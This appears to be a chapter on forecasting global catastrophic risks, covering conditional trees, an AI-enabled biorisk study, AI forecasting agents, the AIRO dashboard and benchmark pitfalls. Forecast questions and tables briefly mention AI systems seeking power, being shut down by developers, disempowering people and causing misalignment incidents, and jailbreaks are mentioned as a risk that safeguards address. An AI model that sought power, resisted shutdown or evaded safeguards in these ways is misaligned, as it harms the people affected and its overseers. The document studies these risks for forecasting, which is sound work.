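As a second illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts to map the route to AI that matches an average adult on economically relevant tasks. One canary was flexible memory, which they expected to unlock continual learning and several other abilities. They drew the links between abilities themselves, so this map is only an example. Since the chapter first appeared in 2021, developers have improved many abilities at once by training larger general-purpose models, so there is much less of a sequence to watch. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that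 the later milestones could follow a canary very quickly, and they warn that a good map could help researchers reach the dangerous capability sooner.

### Conditional trees and the value of a precursor

A causal map helps identify which precursors matter, but it may not show how much each one should change the final estimate. A conditional tree includes those numbers. It starts with a forecaster's probability for the final event and branches on whether each precursor happens.

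McCaslin and colleagues built trees from hour-long interviews with 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They then suggested events, each at least 10% likely by a chosen date, that would raise their estimate a lot. A separate team turned these suggestions into 75 questions with rules for resolving them.

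To compare the questions, let $U$ be the final event and $c$ the precursor. A forecaster's numbers have to satisfy

$$P(U) = P(c)\,P(U \mid c) + P(\neg c)\,P(U \mid \neg c).$$

The size of a change from an old probability $q$ to a new one $p$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information of the precursor is the average change over its two possible outcomes:

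$$V = P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big).$$

An event that would transform the estimate but almost certainly won't happen has a low value, and so does a likely event that would barely change it. The most that anyone could learn is the answer to $U$ itself, which is worth

$$H = -P(U)\ln P(U) - \big(1-P(U)\big)\ln\big(1-P(U)\big).$$

The ratio $V/H$ is therefore the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the precursor would remove on average.

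One superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%. They gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, the vote or free movement, and said this would raise their extinction estimate to 10%. If it doesn't happen, their estimate has to fall to about 0.05%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.1%. These figures give $V \approx 0.0020$ and $H \approx 0.0079$, so learning the answer would remove about 25% of this person's uncertainty on average.

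Most precursors score far lower. The table gives average scores for some of the questions, including a popular one from the forecasting site Metaculus for comparison. "Aligned" means an AI system reliably does what its developers intend.

| Precursor | Deadline | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
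| AI systems keep many people from money, voting or free movement | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test (Metaculus) | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. This is good evidence that popularity is a poor way to choose questions, but the rankings are shaky. Only eight superforecasters took part, and without the one in the example, the average for the second question in the table would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%. An initial screening also worked badly. McCaslin and colleagues added two randomly chosen questions that had done poorly in it, and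 the experts later ranked one of them second among the questions for 2030.

A precursor in a tree doesn't have to cause the final event. A high thermometer reading is a sign of fever, but changing the reading doesn't treat the fever. Officials who use a tree to decide what to prevent need to check which precursors are causes. The scores also depend on people's guesses about how they would change their minds, and those guesses could be wrong.

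### The 2025 biorisk study

A study of AI and epidemics offers a partial check, because one of the precursors it considered has since happened. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

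*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also gives the expected effect of safeguards. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety rules), the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders, and the most advanced models stayed proprietary. The last condition was included because a company can't enforce its safeguards on a model that anyone can download and alter. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

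Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. But when the researchers tested existing models with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. A single forecaster who gave the median answers could not consistently have thought AI more than 20% likely to reach that level, since $0.2 \times 1.5\% = 0.3\%$. Once AI reached it, that forecaster should have raised their estimate of the risk to 1.5%.

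A later survey suggests that people did not react that strongly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question after o3 had passed the test, and the median was again 0.3%. The panel was different, so the result does not show that any forecaster failed to react as they had said they would. The outcome was also slightly broader, because it included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate.

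One likely explanation is that the first panel saw the test as a sign of much wider progress. An expert who imagines AI beating virologists some time after 2030 probably also imagines AI that is far better at everything else. When a model passed the test years early, without all those other abilities, the result was less alarming than the panel had expected. Question writers can reduce this problem by choosing precursors closer to the danger, such as what novices can do in a laboratory.

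Parry and colleagues asked their panel about such a precursor. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had mid-2025 language models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%, respectively. But on computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models could match or beat experts. Good advice from a model may still be little help to someone who has never handled living cells.

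After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents also gave estimates for a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 5% of the internet-only group succeeded. Their median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of the group with AI succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% did. These conditional forecasts are useful because researchers can rerun the trial as models improve.

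Despite the agreement on 0.3%, individual answers also varied widely. In the later panel's first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of recorded incidents, whereas sophisticated modern biological attacks have a base rate of effectively zero.

### Threats that nobody has named

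All of these methods start from a threat that somebody has already thought of. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, gives some idea of how often experts miss the important one. Mouynes graded 135 year-ahead outlooks that 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund, published over a decade. A second researcher scored each outlook independently. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets, and three calls explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio.

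Financial markets are a hard test, because prices already reflect what most investors expect and move most when something surprises them. The 16% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a list of global catastrophes would miss the next one. A pandemic, for instance, was on many lists before 2020. Mouynes's other complaint does apply to such lists. A statement like "AI is a risk" is a theme with no odds or deadline, so its author can never be proved wrong.

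Language models could help by writing thousands of scenarios and questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using them to make question writing cheaper, but did not test whether this would reveal threats that experts overlook. It might not, because a model trained on what people have written about catastrophes may mostly recombine those ideas.

The method in their study could be used to test whether AI can write useful new questions. Raters compared each expert question about AI alignment with the most similar question on a forecasting site and scored the difference from 0 (nearly identical) to 1 (completely different). The average was 0.71. A team could mix AI-written questions with expert ones, hide who wrote each one, and score them all for difference and value of information. A new question adds little if its answer would change nobody's estimate, so the AI's contribution is the number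 of its questions that score well on both.

Even a much longer list will have gaps, which a catch-all question can cover: "Before 2036, will a cause not listed here kill more than a million people within one year?" The list has to be public and fixed before anyone forecasts, with a rule for mixed cases such as a virus designed with AI. Otherwise people will argue afterwards that the disaster was on the list. Seven experienced forecasters who tried a similar exercise for a ten-year period put the chance of an unlisted catastrophe at 21%, about the same as for a natural pandemic and twice as high as for AI.

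Forecasters can check such a number by also estimating the chance that anything kills a million people in a year. If they say 30% for any cause and 24% for at least one listed cause, they have left 6% for disasters that come only from unlisted causes. Answering 2% to the catch-all would contradict those two forecasts.

Smaller incidents give another estimate of what is missing. Suppose a scanner records 200 serious incidents in a year, and ten of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing formula, a standard method for estimating how much remains undiscovered, puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at about $10/200 = 5\%$. This assumes that next year's incidents come from the same mix as last year's, but a new technology could easily change that mix.

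A catch-all question has no specific precursors to watch, and a health agency can't use the answer to decide which vaccine to make. A high probability is still a reason to pay for preparations that help in many disasters, such as food stocks, backup communications and an emergency team with money it can spend immediately.

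## Producing probabilities with AI models

A language model can give a probability for almost any question within seconds, but its first answer is often poor. AI forecasting systems therefore make a general-purpose model search for evidence, forecast the same question several times and combine the results. Since September 2026, a public dashboard has used models this way to produce weekly estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe.

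### How a forecasting agent answers one question

A forecasting agent is a language model that can choose what to look up before it answers. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) tried one from the company FutureSearch for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had just started a project to end respiratory infections, and Alexander asked the agent how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The agent divided the research among three helper agents, read 212 sources and answered 7%. This took five minutes and cost $8.

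The explanation that came with the answer contains the usual steps of a forecast:

1. Find a base rate: fifty years of work on cold vaccines had failed, and even the COVID-19 lockdowns reduced infections with the commonest cold viruses only modestly.
2. Search for current evidence: the project's own plan put its first products at least five to seven years away.
3. Argue both sides: the project was new and credible, but more than 200 viruses cause colds, and few people would use a nasal spray regularly to avoid a mild illness.
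4. Give a number: success needed several unlikely things to happen together, so the probability was low.

A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could draw on the same published evidence, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

Models usually search in a loop. *TimeSeek* (2026) tested ten models on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. After each search, the model chose whether to search again or give its forecast. The researchers hid the market prices so that the models would not anchor on them.

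*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the first step, choosing a starting estimate, is the weakest for an AI catastrophe, which has no close precedent. An agent will still produce a number. It may start from expert surveys or from the record of earlier technologies, which can lead to very different answers. Anyone reading such a forecast should check the starting estimate before the news stories that the agent cites.

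### What each step adds

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of several of these steps in a system the team built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents research the question independently. Another agent, the supervisor, then looks for points on which they disagree, such as the right base rate, and runs further searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten agents' forecasts. Finally, a formula pushes the result away from 50%.

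The table gives Brier scores on 498 questions from the forecasting test ForecastBench, on which the median superforecaster answer scored 0.1110. The comparisons overlap, so the gains can't be added together.

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs its own searches | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| The system averages ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
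| A supervisor researches disagreements | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| A formula pushes forecasts away from 50% | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

Searching matters far more when the answer depends on recent news. On 64 questions from live prediction markets, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, and the score without search is worse than answering 50% every time would give. Seeing the market price also helped, even when the agent could search, improving the score from 0.085 to 0.075 on a set of 76 questions. But few questions about catastrophes have an active market whose price an agent could use.

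Repeating the forecast helps because each run can take a different path through the evidence and may miss something important. Most of the gain comes from the first five runs. Alur and colleagues also tried a simpler supervisor that read the ten forecasts and gave its own number without doing research. It scored 0.1168, worse than a plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. The better supervisor's advantage therefore seems to come from its extra searches.

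The final correction deals with a tendency of language models to stay too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues found that changing the instructions did little to fix this, so they adjust the answer afterwards with a method called Platt scaling. If $p$ is the forecast and $\hat p$ the corrected one, then

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \sqrt{3}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The quantity on each side is a log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't. The formula turns 60% into 67% and 20% into 8%.

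On catastrophe questions, the same formula lowers forecasts sharply, from 6% to 0.8% and from 0.5% to 0.01%. Alur and colleagues measured the largest improvements for forecasts of 60–80% and 20–40%, so their results give little reason to cut a 6% risk of disaster to 0.8%.

Another common adjustment does the opposite, keeping forecasts away from 0% and 100%. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) limits every forecast to between 5% and 95%, because its scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong. That is reasonable for questions about elections and company announcements, but it would give every catastrophe at least a 5% chance, however unlikely it is. A team that adapts a successful tournament system to existential risks should check for both adjustments first.

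### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the dashboard mentioned above, on 11 September 2026. AIRO uses the four eligible models, with only one allowed per family, that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

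The four models in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) work separately. Every week, each one chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of the sources that mattered most. AIRO publishes each model's forecast and uses the unweighted median as its headline figure.

A catastrophe in AIRO is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The models estimate the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and of one with AI as the proximate cause, over periods ranging from six months to the rest of the century. They also estimate the chance that AI leaves humanity alive but disempowered. Other questions cover the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents (cases where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions). These questions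 have lower thresholds, which illness or economic damage can also meet. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million of damage.

The table compares AIRO's launch figures of 10 September 2026 with median forecasts from the experts on the institute's human panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The experts answered similar questions in May and June.

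| Period | AI-caused: AIRO | AI-caused: LEAP experts | Any cause: AIRO | Any cause: LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts differ from the experts' mostly on AI. Subtracting the AI figure from the total for 2050 leaves 2.5 percentage points for other causes in AIRO and 2.2 in LEAP. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the two sets of forecasts are similar for pandemics and nuclear war.

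AIRO's figures also imply that most of the danger comes after the first year. The risk of an AI-caused catastrophe is 0.01% in the first year, then averages about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030. It roughly doubles to 0.29% a year between 2031 and 2050, then falls back to 0.14% a year for the rest of the century. A government that looked only at the 12-month forecast would therefore see very little reason to prepare, even though many defences take years to build.

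LEAP's experts gave much higher estimates when they assumed rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute described one future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% in the first and 5% in the second. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

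Most of the experts expect smaller disasters. Their median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62%, compared with 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, the experts think it is as likely as not to happen by 2035. These forecasts will be much easier to check than the 2% forecast for a global catastrophe.

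Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute described a 2022 tournament that used the same 10% threshold. The median superforecaster put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, and the median domain expert put it at 5%. AIRO's 6% is close to the 2022 experts' estimate but well above what LEAP's experts say now. The older estimates don't show which of the two is more accurate, and none of these groups has a record of forecasting events on this scale.

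### Faster AI progress and the risk of catastrophe

AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. Each model first forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead. For 10 March 2027, the median forecast was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming the top score reaches the 75th percentile of its first forecast. Under this assumption, the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

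A policy that holds the score down would not necessarily reduce the risk by a similar factor, because a high score and a catastrophe may have a common cause, such as a race between AI companies. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intense race. With a race, there is an 80% chance of a high score and a 0.85% chance of a catastrophe. Without one, the chances are 20% and 0.15%. Suppose also that the score has no effect on the chance of a catastrophe.

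The overall risk of a catastrophe is then 0.5%. But 80% of high scores occur during a race, so the risk given a high score is

$$0.8 \times 0.85\% + 0.2 \times 0.15\% = 0.71\%,$$

which is 1.42 times the overall risk. In this example, a rule that kept the score down without ending the race would achieve nothing.

Statisticians write the risk when someone observes a high score as $P(C \mid H)$, and the risk when someone intervenes to produce one as $P(C \mid do(H))$. In the example, these are 0.71% and 0.5%. AIRO's factor of 1.42 compares $P(C \mid H)$ with the overall risk, but a policymaker needs to know the effect of an intervention. That effect could also be larger than the factor suggests. If rapid progress frightens governments into regulating AI, the forecast for a high score includes the benefit of the new rules, so it understates the danger of the technology itself.

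The Forecasting Research Institute's launch white paper includes preliminary forecasts that assume particular policies, and the same problem can affect them. Governments often pass strict laws after a frightening incident, so forecasters might rightly expect more danger in a world with a strict law, even if the law helps. It would be better to ask them to imagine that a lottery decides whether the law passes, and that everything up to that day is the same either way. Their forecasts would then estimate the law's effect, although nobody could score them unless a government really held such a lottery.

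Conditional forecasts also need more testing. Alur and colleagues evaluated their system only on unconditional questions and say that conditional ones would take significant further work. There is at least one simple check. AIRO's models also forecast the risk for scores above and below their median. These two cases should be equally likely, so each model's two forecasts must average to its overall forecast, as in a conditional tree.

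### Median, mean and log odds

At launch, the four models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must have averaged 6%. That is enough to work out what other ways of combining the forecasts would have given:

| Method | Risk by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Median | 6% |
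| Mean | 5.3% |
| Average of the log odds | about 4.5% |
| Average of the log odds, then the $\sqrt{3}$ correction | about 0.5% |

The first three estimates are fairly close. The last is one-twelfth of the median, although it uses the same forecasts and a correction that improved scores on ordinary questions. Readers can therefore learn little from a published risk estimate unless they know how the forecasts were combined and adjusted.

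AIRO's choice of the median is reasonable for a headline, because a single extreme answer can't move it far. This matters most with careless forecasters. On the ForecastBench questions, the median of the public's answers scored 0.1450 and the mean scored 0.1586. Alur and colleagues found almost no difference between the median and the mean for ten runs of the same AI model.

The median of several models' forecasts is a poor choice for an alarm. Suppose three models put the risk of a pandemic this year at 0.01%, and a fourth finds a report the others missed and puts it at 10%. The median stays at 0.01%, but the mean rises to 2.5%. Someone who thinks each model is equally likely to be right should use the mean. A warning system should also alert an analyst to any single forecast far above the rest, so that the analyst can read the evidence behind it.

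Replacing a model can also shift the forecast when nothing in the world has changed. If a new model that gave 1.5% had replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median for 2050 would have fallen from 6% to between 3% and 3.75% without any news. AIRO selects models by their test scores, so it will inevitably replace some of them. Running the old and new sets side by side for a week would show how much of a jump came from the replacement.

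Another approach is to give more weight to models that have forecast well. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, learned weights from past ForecastBench questions and tested them on other questions. In 11 of 16 groups of models, some pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. Adding further models did not consistently help. But no catastrophe forecasts have resolved "yes", so AIRO would have to take its weights from ordinary questions, and a model that forecasts share prices well may not forecast extinction well.

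### Why four models are not four independent opinions

Combining forecasts works when the forecasters make different mistakes. For $k$ forecasts $p_i$ with mean $\bar p$, and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0, an exact formula gives the benefit:

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the Brier score of the mean forecast. The first term on the right is the forecasters' average score, and the second measures how much their forecasts differ. If two models' forecasts are 20% and 40% and the event doesn't happen, their average score is 0.10, but their mean forecast of 30% scores 0.09. If both forecasts had been 30%, averaging them would not have improved the score.

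Aitchison and colleagues tested this on 113 questions with five models. They looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among the models, and the best combination included Grok 4, which was only third best by itself. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the remaining models gave very similar forecasts. These differences are rough because they chose and scored the best combination on the same questions, but the results suggest that an unusual model can improve the combined forecast more than another strong one.

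Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. All three also tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. If every pair of $k$ equally good forecasters has an error correlation of $r$, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. Four models with a correlation of 0.77 are then worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, four people would be worth 2.5.

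These figures exaggerate how much the models share the same faults. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who both correctly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will therefore have identical errors, although neither has made a mistake. Because some of the 0.77 is luck of this kind, and the models in AIRO are much newer, it would be wrong to say that AIRO contains 1.2 opinions.

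Other evidence still suggests that models share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of tests, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. AIRO chooses the highest scorers, so it may select models that make especially similar errors. The models it used at launch also came from only two companies, both with a commercial interest in how dangerous AI appears.

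In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. A group of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question agreed much less, with the middle 90% answering between 0% and 70%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did.

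Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, and notes that 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or other forecasts. The 241 models therefore shouldn't be counted as 241 separate votes for 10%. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could mean that more capable models estimate a higher risk, but price is only a rough measure of capability.

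Kauk's models had no web access, whereas AIRO's search the web. Searching brings in new evidence but can also make the models' forecasts more alike, because searches for the risk of an AI catastrophe soon turn up the same few expert surveys. A model could also find AIRO's forecasts from the week before and treat them as independent support for its own. Alur and colleagues blocked prediction market websites in some of their tests, and AIRO could likewise block published risk estimates for one of its models.

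That would not remove estimates already in the model's training data. Kauk suggests withholding them from training as well, which only a developer could do. If a model trained this way also gave about 6% by 2050, its answer would be stronger evidence than the answers of several more models trained on the same surveys.

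## Testing whether the forecasts deserve trust

Evaluators usually test a forecaster by asking questions that will be settled within months and comparing the answers with those of skilled people. On these tests, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters. But the tests include almost no catastrophes, and too few catastrophes happen to score forecasts of them. Evaluators can also use several indirect checks to identify bad forecasters, but passing these checks doesn't show that a forecaster is right.

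### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding questions about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that no model can have seen the answers in its training data. Software writes the "dataset" questions, such as whether armed clashes in a region will increase, by filling in templates from databases. The "market" questions come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket and more often concern one-off events. The institute compares the models' scores with those of superforecasters and the general public.

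In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence and combines the forecasts of several models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

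The human data in this comparison is out of date. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the 2026 questions, and it admits that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new answers from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment raised two further objections in *Not So Fast*. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little judgment. Models may also copy the market price, since the institute itself had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market's. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to be sceptical. But copying would help little in forecasting catastrophes, because they rarely have an active market.

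### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus hides the human forecasts from bots so that they can't copy them. In its spring 2026 tournament, it gave the same 99 questions to AI bots and to ten professional forecasters it had chosen for their record on the site. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. The AI team was the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the 99 shared questions.

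If the bot team gave probability $b$ to the outcome that occurred and the professionals gave it $h$, the bots' head-to-head score is

$$100 \ln \frac{b}{h}.$$

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. If the bots gave a 40% chance to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 50%, the bots score $-22$. The table shows the average score per question in each season.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
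|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time. This does not prove that the teams are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could still have been nearly five points better.

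Wilson also combined all 274 bots into one team, which scored −12.08, about as badly as the top-ten team of 2024. Adding weak forecasters can therefore undo two years of progress. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) attributes much of AI agents' forecasting success to the amount of research they can do. One agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files to answer a single question. He works with Preseen, the company that built this agent, but warns that good placings in open tournaments are more like "exhibition results" than strict comparisons. He adds that the agents sometimes misapply probability or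 rely too heavily on their own reasoning.

### How a test can overstate skill

ForecastBench and Metaculus can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. Developers who want faster results use backtesting, in which a model receives only information from before some past date and forecasts what happened next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways for the answers to leak into such a test.

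One leak comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a tester in 2025 includes a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", because its answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. In a backtest on human extinction, every question would have this flaw, because the test can only be run if humans have survived.

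Search engines are another source of leaks. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic, still featured prominently. Even if every page has the right date, today's search engine ranks old pages by what later mattered. This is especially dangerous for a team testing whether its scanner would have caught COVID-19. A safer test would use an archive of news from 2019 and a simple keyword search that uses no later data.

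Models can also contain information about events after the cutoff their developers state. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023, and the model normally responded that it had no information about anything later. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. That answer may have been a guess based on earlier news, but Paleka and colleagues still recommend leaving a gap of a few months between a model's stated cutoff and the first test question.

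Tests on future events avoid these leaks but can still reward luck. Many questions about 2025 depended on who won the American election of November 2024. In September 2024, an honest forecaster would have averaged over both results, but one that treated a particular candidate's victory as certain would have had roughly an even chance of doing very well on all of those questions at once. When a leaderboard has dozens of systems, the winner is likely to be one that bet on one outcome and guessed right. Testing the same system in several separate periods makes luck less likely to decide the ranking.

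The mix of questions also matters. In one count, 3,220 of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. A high score on those questions is good evidence that an AI can project conflict figures, but much weaker evidence that it can foresee a new kind of weapon.

Average Brier scores also improve little when a forecaster foresees rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the rest scores 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.10, and ranks higher because lower scores are better. A team choosing an early-warning system from such a ranking would pick the wrong one, so it should score the rare events separately.

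### A million forecasts and their biased subjects

A much larger study of human forecasts, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The questions covered twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that events given a probability of $p$% happened about $p$% of the time.

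The average hid some consistent errors. Blizovsky (2026) notes in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, a Hebrew report on the Tel Aviv University study, that the forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology and too low for elections. Conflict and technology are the most important of these subjects for predicting existential risk. A model that learns from these sites or copies their prices will probably raise too many alarms about war. Correcting the average error across all subjects would not help, because that error is close to zero.

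### Why catastrophes take centuries to score

Suppose two forecasters disagree about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. One says 0.3%, the median in the 2025 biorisk study, and the other says 1.5%, that study's figure for a world where AI matches expert virologists. If 0.3% is correct, the number of years needed to show it depends on how much evidence each year provides.

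Let $q = 0.003$ be the true risk and $p = 0.015$ the mistaken forecast. A year without an epidemic is slightly more likely if the risk is 0.3%, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the correct forecaster by

$$\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{0.997}{0.985} \approx 1.012.$$

A year with an epidemic multiplies those odds by $q/p = 0.2$. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the average gain per year is

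$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \approx -0.0048 + 0.0121 \approx 0.0072.$$

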